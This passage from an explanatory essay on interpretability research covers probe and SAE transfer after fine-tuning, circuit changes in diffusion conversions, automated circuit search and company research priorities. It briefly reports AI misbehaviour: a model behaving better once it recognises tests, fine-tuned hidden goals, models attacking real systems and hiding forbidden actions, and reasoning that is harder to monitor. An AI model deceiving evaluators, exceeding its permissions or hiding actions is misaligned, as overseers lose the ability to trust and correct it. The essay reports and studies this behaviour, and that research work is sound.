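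An experiment by Korznikov and colleagues shows how neurons can come to mix concepts. They trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers of 8,192 neurons. A typical dense neuron combined about 150 of the sparse ones, often with unrelated meanings. Compressing a wide, sparse computation into fewer neurons can therefore mix concepts, but the experiment doesn't establish whether ordinary training does the same.

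The case for weight sparsity is less affected, because weight sparsity simplifies the connections between neurons as well as the neurons themselves. In ordinary models, though, a circuit search sometimes finds that about a hundred neurons are enough for a particular task, and condensation would have to improve on that to justify the extra training. Senthil Kumar compared circuits made of attention heads and whole MLPs, so it is unclear whether condensation would improve on a search for neurons in the unmodified model.

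## Obstacles to repeating the cycle

Condensing one behaviour in a model did not make other behaviours easier to find, and most of the methods described so far have a similar limitation. The amount of work a second round saves depends on whether old tools still work on the new model, how many resources each round takes, and whether researchers can tell that their tools are improving.

### Tools on a retrained model

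A tool can fail on a retrained model even when the model still represents the same information. Suppose a probe detects deception by reading the first of two coordinates. Training then rotates the activations by 90 degrees, which moves the information to the second coordinate. The old probe then reads something unrelated. A researcher who runs the same texts through both models can work out the rotation and correct the probe without labelling any new examples. If there is no simple relation between how the two models represent deception, the researcher has to train a new probe.

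Patrick Leask and Noura Al Moubayed found that the first situation occurs. According to their 2026 abstract, published by the research training programme MATS, they used probes whose results stay the same when the space of activations is rotated, stretched or shifted. In some cases, these simple changes partly explained why probes did poorly when moved from a base model to a fine-tuned one. The structure of the space had changed less than other methods suggested.

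Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) often still work after a model is fine-tuned, too. In 2024 Connor Kissane, Robert Krzyzanowski and colleagues trained SAEs on base models, which have only learned to predict text, and applied them to the chat models made from them. The SAEs worked about as well on the chat versions of Mistral 7B and a small Qwen model as on the base versions, but not on the chat version of the first Gemma 2B. An SAE can also reconstruct activations well on average but miss something important. In a follow-up, the same group found that SAEs trained on general text were much worse at capturing a chat model's refusal direction with a few features than SAEs trained on chats.

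Researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. If this holds widely, descriptions of a base model's neurons should remain useful after fine-tuning. A circuit diagram is more likely to become inaccurate, because a neuron can keep detecting the same thing while later layers use its output differently. The probes in Goodfire's hallucination experiment also kept working on the trained model, though the experiment was designed to put little optimization pressure on them.

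Some newer tools can handle more than one model. Barez's University of Oxford agenda, *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, mentions two. Activation oracles can answer questions about fine-tuned versions of the model they were trained on. Crosscoders learn a single dictionary of features for several models, so researchers can compare the models feature by feature. A crosscoder saves less work than an oracle because researchers have to retrain it for each new model.

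Even an imperfect tool can save work if it is easy to check. Suppose a check takes a tenth as much work as building a new tool, and half of old tools pass. The average work per tool is then 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6 of the work of always building a new one. If only one tool in ten passes, the average is 0.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1, so checking saves no work. The check must also detect when a tool still gives plausible readings but no longer detects the right thing.

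Using interpretability tools during training is also difficult because the model keeps changing while they run. Goodfire calls this perhaps the most challenging problem for its programme, which must also account for how different parts of a model adapt to one another.

### Circuits after conversion to a diffusion model

*Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* reports what happens to circuits after a much larger change, in which an ordinary language model is retrained as a masked diffusion model. An ordinary model predicts each token from the ones before it, while a masked diffusion model starts with blanks and fills them in over several steps, using the text on both sides. Retraining an existing model this way takes far less compute than training a masked diffusion model from scratch.

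The researchers studied two such pairs, Qwen2.5 with Dream and Llama 2 with DiffuLLaMA. Each model has about 7 billion parameters. In two of the four tasks, the models name the indirect object or give a year later than one in the prompt, and the answer follows from the earlier text. In the other two, they build an arithmetic expression that equals a target number or fill in a missing phrase, and the answer depends on the whole sequence.

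For each task and model pair, the comparison used 500 examples that both models answered correctly. It scored each model's connections with EAP-IG and kept the 1,000 most important. If the two lists have a Jaccard index of J, they share 2,000J/(1 + J) connections. The table gives the approximate number of shared connections and the average layer of the important components, weighted by importance.

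| Task | Shared connections, Qwen pair | Shared connections, Llama pair | Average layer, Qwen pair | Average layer, Llama pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 320 | 160 | 17.5 → 20.4 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Later year | 450 | 100 | 18.7 → 14.4 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Arithmetic expression | 16 | 60 | 16.5 → 4.8 | 17.1 → 5.3 |
| Missing phrase | 370 | 35 | 13.7 → 3.8 | 13.1 → 3.9 |

The clearest pattern is that the important computation moved about ten layers earlier in both pairs on the two tasks that depend on the whole sequence, but slightly later on the indirect-object task.

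The connections fit the division between tasks less well. The researchers conclude that when the answer follows from earlier text, the models largely kept their inherited pathways or changed only modestly where computation happens. Yet fewer than half of the top connections remained on these tasks, and only 10–16% did in the Llama pair. The Qwen pair kept more connections for the missing phrase than for the indirect object. Some of the mismatch may come from the search method, since repeated searches of a single model also return different circuits.

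So in a second round of research, an old circuit can suggest where to look but can't replace a new search. The diffusion models also seemed to rely less on sharply specialised components, which would make their parts harder to label. But converting a model to diffusion changes its training goal, its training data and which tokens it can use, all at once. Ordinary fine-tuning still trains the model to predict the next token from earlier ones, so it probably disturbs circuits less.

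### Engineering costs

Developers can use a working tool in training only if they can connect it to their software. Neel Nanda argued in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* that this would be hard at leading companies, but commenters questioned whether that was true of probes. One asked why a company couldn't run a probe on the activations and add its score to the reward in reinforcement learning. Nanda accepted that this would "only be fairly annoying rather than very annoying".

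Developers could run the probe while the model writes its responses, which requires access to activations in software designed to generate text quickly, or they could run it afterwards by having the model read the finished responses. By a common rule of thumb, reading or writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. Writing a response and training on it therefore takes about eight operations per parameter for each token, and a second reading adds two, or 25%. The increase in time should be smaller, because a model can read the tokens of a finished text in parallel but has to write them one at a time.

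A commenter replied that adding a probe would take "at most a few days" and wouldn't be risky, since a probe uses hardly any memory or computing power. The commenter didn't expect retraining the probe regularly to be much harder. Nanda thought it would be, because retraining adds an unusual operation in the middle of training. He also argued that companies have good reason to avoid added complexity when a failed run is so expensive. Another commenter doubted that post-training is that delicate, given how many kinds of feedback developers already combine in it.

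Their estimates leave out most of the interpretability work. A few days might be enough to connect a finished probe, but someone must first decide what to detect, collect labelled examples and check that the probe works. For its hallucination probes, Goodfire needed labels for about 5 million claims. The engineering is also easier to reuse. Once a company's software can pass activations to a probe, it can do the same for the next model, even if that model needs a new probe.

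Nanda also doubted that an outside company could remove these costs. He thought the hard parts were making a method work on a company's own systems and finding the exact recipe for its model, and that an outsider could do neither. A large developer might pay once for the idea, but its staff would learn enough from using it to continue alone. He didn't expect the price to exceed about $25 million. He thought companies that fine-tune open models might be better customers, because they are more numerous and have less expertise. Those companies would also gain the most from tools that transfer, if many of them start from the same base model.

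### Measuring whether tools improve

Researchers can spend years improving a tool without knowing whether it has become more useful. Google DeepMind's interpretability team believes this happened in its 2024 work on SAEs. New designs reconstructed activations more accurately with the same number of active features, but the team didn't know how small the error had to be for an SAE to be useful. It thinks it learned little about this in the first six months, and much more once it tried SAEs on practical tasks.

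Goodfire argues that training can provide the missing measure. Machine learning advances quickly when researchers can work on raising a score that reflects what they want. In Goodfire's view, most proposed tests of interpretability either measure something with no clear link to a useful outcome or require abilities that are still far off. Training directly tests whether a team can use its tools to produce the model it wants. Goodfire expects each improvement in the tools to make training work a little better, so researchers should see progress long before they fully understand a model. It also wants a broad set of training tasks, partly because failures would expose gaps that researchers might otherwise overlook.

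A training result is a better measure than reconstruction error, but it depends on more than the tool. Suppose one version of a system reduces hallucinations by 40% and the next by 50%. If the new version still reaches 48% with the old tool put back, the new tool accounts for only two of the ten points. To measure progress in interpretability, a team has to change only the tool, keeping the data and training algorithm fixed. It also needs to compare a very simple tool, because that may score just as well.

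Anthropic's 2025 tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 are an example, although they concerned evaluation, not training. The rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, apparently because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. Google DeepMind's team notes that the best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and that SAEs did no better despite years of work on them. An outcome score would correctly show that the simple vector was useful, but it would give researchers no reason to think they understood the model better.

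Outcome scores can also undervalue tools that find unexpected problems. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says SAEs are good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but do worse than simpler methods when researchers already know which concept they want. Training targets are usually known concepts. A score for reducing hallucinations, for example, would not measure a tool's discovery of an odd pattern in the training data, such as the stories about fish.

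Google DeepMind's team therefore also recommends tests of understanding. In one such test, some researchers fine-tune a model to have a hidden goal, and others try to discover it. Researchers can then compare tools against a known answer without having to train a better model.

But the test may be too easy. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) showed that fine-tuning on a narrow subject changes a model's activations even on the first few tokens of unrelated text. Adding this difference to the model's activations made it write text resembling the fine-tuning data. An AI agent with access to the difference identified the subject much better than agents that could only question the model. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the traces. Minder and colleagues warn that narrowly fine-tuned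 models may be unrealistic substitutes for models with broader training, such as chat models. A tool could therefore score well on hidden goals by finding these traces and still fail on a goal that arose during normal training.

Some researchers object to judging interpretability by its practical results at all. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post argued that the most important discoveries come from curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be used. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller steps. The team's own method lets researchers follow their curiosity for a limited time, ideally two weeks, before they look for a task that tests what they think they have found.

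### Automating the search for circuits

If AI systems could do most of this work, researchers might be able to repeat it for every new model. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) tried to automate the search for circuits in a way that improves with experience. With existing methods, Khadka writes, "the effort spent finding one circuit does nothing for the next".

Khadka used reinforcement learning to train a small network that prunes GPT-2 small.

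1. For a given behaviour, EAP-IG ranks the model's roughly 32,000 connections, and the search starts with the top 3,000.
2. At each step, the network removes up to 30 connections, removes every connection leaving one component, or stops.
3. The reward increases as the circuit gets smaller, with a large penalty if its faithfulness falls below a target.

Khadka trained the network on 12 behaviours, four variants of each of three tasks, then froze it and tested it on seven new behaviours. Earlier researchers had identified the important components for six of the seven, and the network's circuits included all or nearly all of those components, such as 11 of the 12 for subject-verb agreement.

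Brief extra training on each new behaviour made the circuits smaller. For a simple logic problem, the circuit shrank from 1,175 connections to 290, and its faithfulness rose from 0.83 to 0.92. The circuits were also far smaller than those from a network trained on the new behaviour from scratch, so earlier training on other circuits did help.

But a separate search for each behaviour still finds smaller circuits with less computation, so the experience hasn't yet saved any work compared with the best alternative. EAP-IG must also rank the connections again for each new behaviour. All the experiments used one small model, so they don't show whether the network could help with a different model. Khadka automated only the search, so a person or another system must still work out what each component does.

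AI systems can do some of that interpretation too. Goodfire's agents, for example, have written descriptions of neurons and tested them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a method that explains activations in ordinary language. Like an SAE, the method learns by encoding activations and reconstructing them, but it encodes them as text. The text has to contain enough information to recover the activation, so nobody needs to supply correct explanations for training.

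### From explanations to repairs

Barez proposes automating the rest of the cycle, including the repair. In the agenda's main example, a doctor uses an AI model for diagnosis and suspects a mistake. The system explains that the model linked a patient's tiredness to iron deficiency because this is common in the patient's age group. The doctor replies that the assumption doesn't apply to this patient's particular group, and an AI agent then takes over.

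1. It turns the doctor's correction into a hypothesis about which internal parts are responsible.
2. It uses interpretability tools to find them.
3. It tries several editing methods in parallel and predicts their side effects.
4. It makes the best edit permanent and checks that the model can still diagnose iron deficiency in other patients.

Barez expects the agent to learn which tools suit which kinds of correction. That knowledge would carry over from one repair to the next, and possibly to a new model. But the agenda is still a proposal, and it relies on finding the right place to edit. Where researchers found a stored fact in a model didn't predict where an edit would work best.

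Damage from permanent edits can also accumulate. If each edit independently had a 1% chance of causing harm that the checks missed, the chance of making 100 edits without such harm would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Each edit also changes the model that the agent has to interpret next time.

### Agents that do alignment research

Agents can already carry out a full cycle of research when the goal is easy to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built agents from Claude Opus 4.8 and gave them ten problems, including deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and tried to improve the model's scores on several safety benchmarks.

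The best methods greatly reduced all ten problems while largely preserving the models' general ability. They also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The methods that 28 experienced researchers developed for the same benchmarks in up to eight hours did worse than the agents' best. Giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't help.

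The methods carried over to larger models, so developers could try them on a new model without repeating the research. But the agents' task was to find training methods and data, which they could do without explaining what happens inside a model. Automation can therefore also improve the methods that compete with interpretability. If agents can find a good fix by trying many kinds of training data, knowing the mechanism is less useful than it was when each attempt took a person several days.

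Chen and colleagues chose well-understood problems with public benchmarks, where agents could make progress by adapting published ideas and testing them. Agents may have more difficulty using a finding about a model's internals to design a better training method, especially if nobody has used a similar finding before. GPT-6 Astra's edit to Qwen falls in between, since the agent found the looping direction itself but used a known kind of intervention.

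Someone also has to check what the agents report. In interpretability, a plausible explanation can be wrong, and checking it may take as much work as finding it. Agents reduce the work in each round only if researchers can verify a finding with less effort than they would need to make it themselves. A benchmark score is quick to verify, but checking that a circuit is complete requires many further interventions.

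### What AI companies have chosen to work on

AI companies can see their own costs and results, so their choices are some evidence of how large these obstacles are. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had moved away from trying to almost completely reverse-engineer models. It now chooses problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and starts with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probes and reading a model's written reasoning. It develops more complicated methods only when those fail.

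One reason the team gave was that more capable models had made it possible to study behaviour such as recognising when they are being tested. Another was that progress on full reverse-engineering had been disappointing. The team also saw no sign that the errors in SAE reconstructions would go away, or that models designed to be interpretable would become efficient enough for the largest systems. It still regards complete reverse-engineering as one reasonable bet among several, but thinks an additional researcher will usually achieve more by working on practical problems.

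Anthropic's team made a similar change over the following year. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team used to focus mainly on a long-term plan to break models into understandable components and describe how they work together. It now focuses more on research that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on studying models at other levels of detail.

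Lindsey is motivated more by demand for interpretability than by disappointment with it. Anthropic's models have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" during these incidents. Newer models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

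This could change the result of comparisons with simpler methods. Reading a model's written reasoning is one of the easiest ways to investigate its behaviour, so interpretability tools have often had to outperform it. If written reasoning becomes less informative, a tool that examines activations could become the better choice without improving. Companies would also have more reason to pay for adapting such tools to each new model.

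In November 2026, the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four organisations, alongside Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, that will independently examine the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but objected that their access falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

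OpenAI had also considered buying Goodfire, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. Altman and other leaders spoke with the company several times while OpenAI staff were trying to understand how its models had caused security breaches. The reported price is at least 200 times what Nanda expected a developer to pay for a method of training on internals. But that price was for a whole company and its staff, and OpenAI's immediate need was to explain what its models had done.

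The arrangement OpenAI announced is for assessment, not training. Goodfire also develops training methods, so its role makes the question of independent checks more important. OpenAI's rules require assessors to disclose conflicts of interest and include cooling-off periods.

None of the three companies described its decision as a response to a cycle in which interpretability improves training and training improves interpretability. This is only weak evidence that no such cycle exists, because companies may not reveal how they train their best models. Urgent safety problems could also draw researchers away from work that would be useful later. But the two teams that explained their priorities in detail had years of experience with the most ambitious form of interpretability, and both chose to put more effort into partial explanations that they could use soon.
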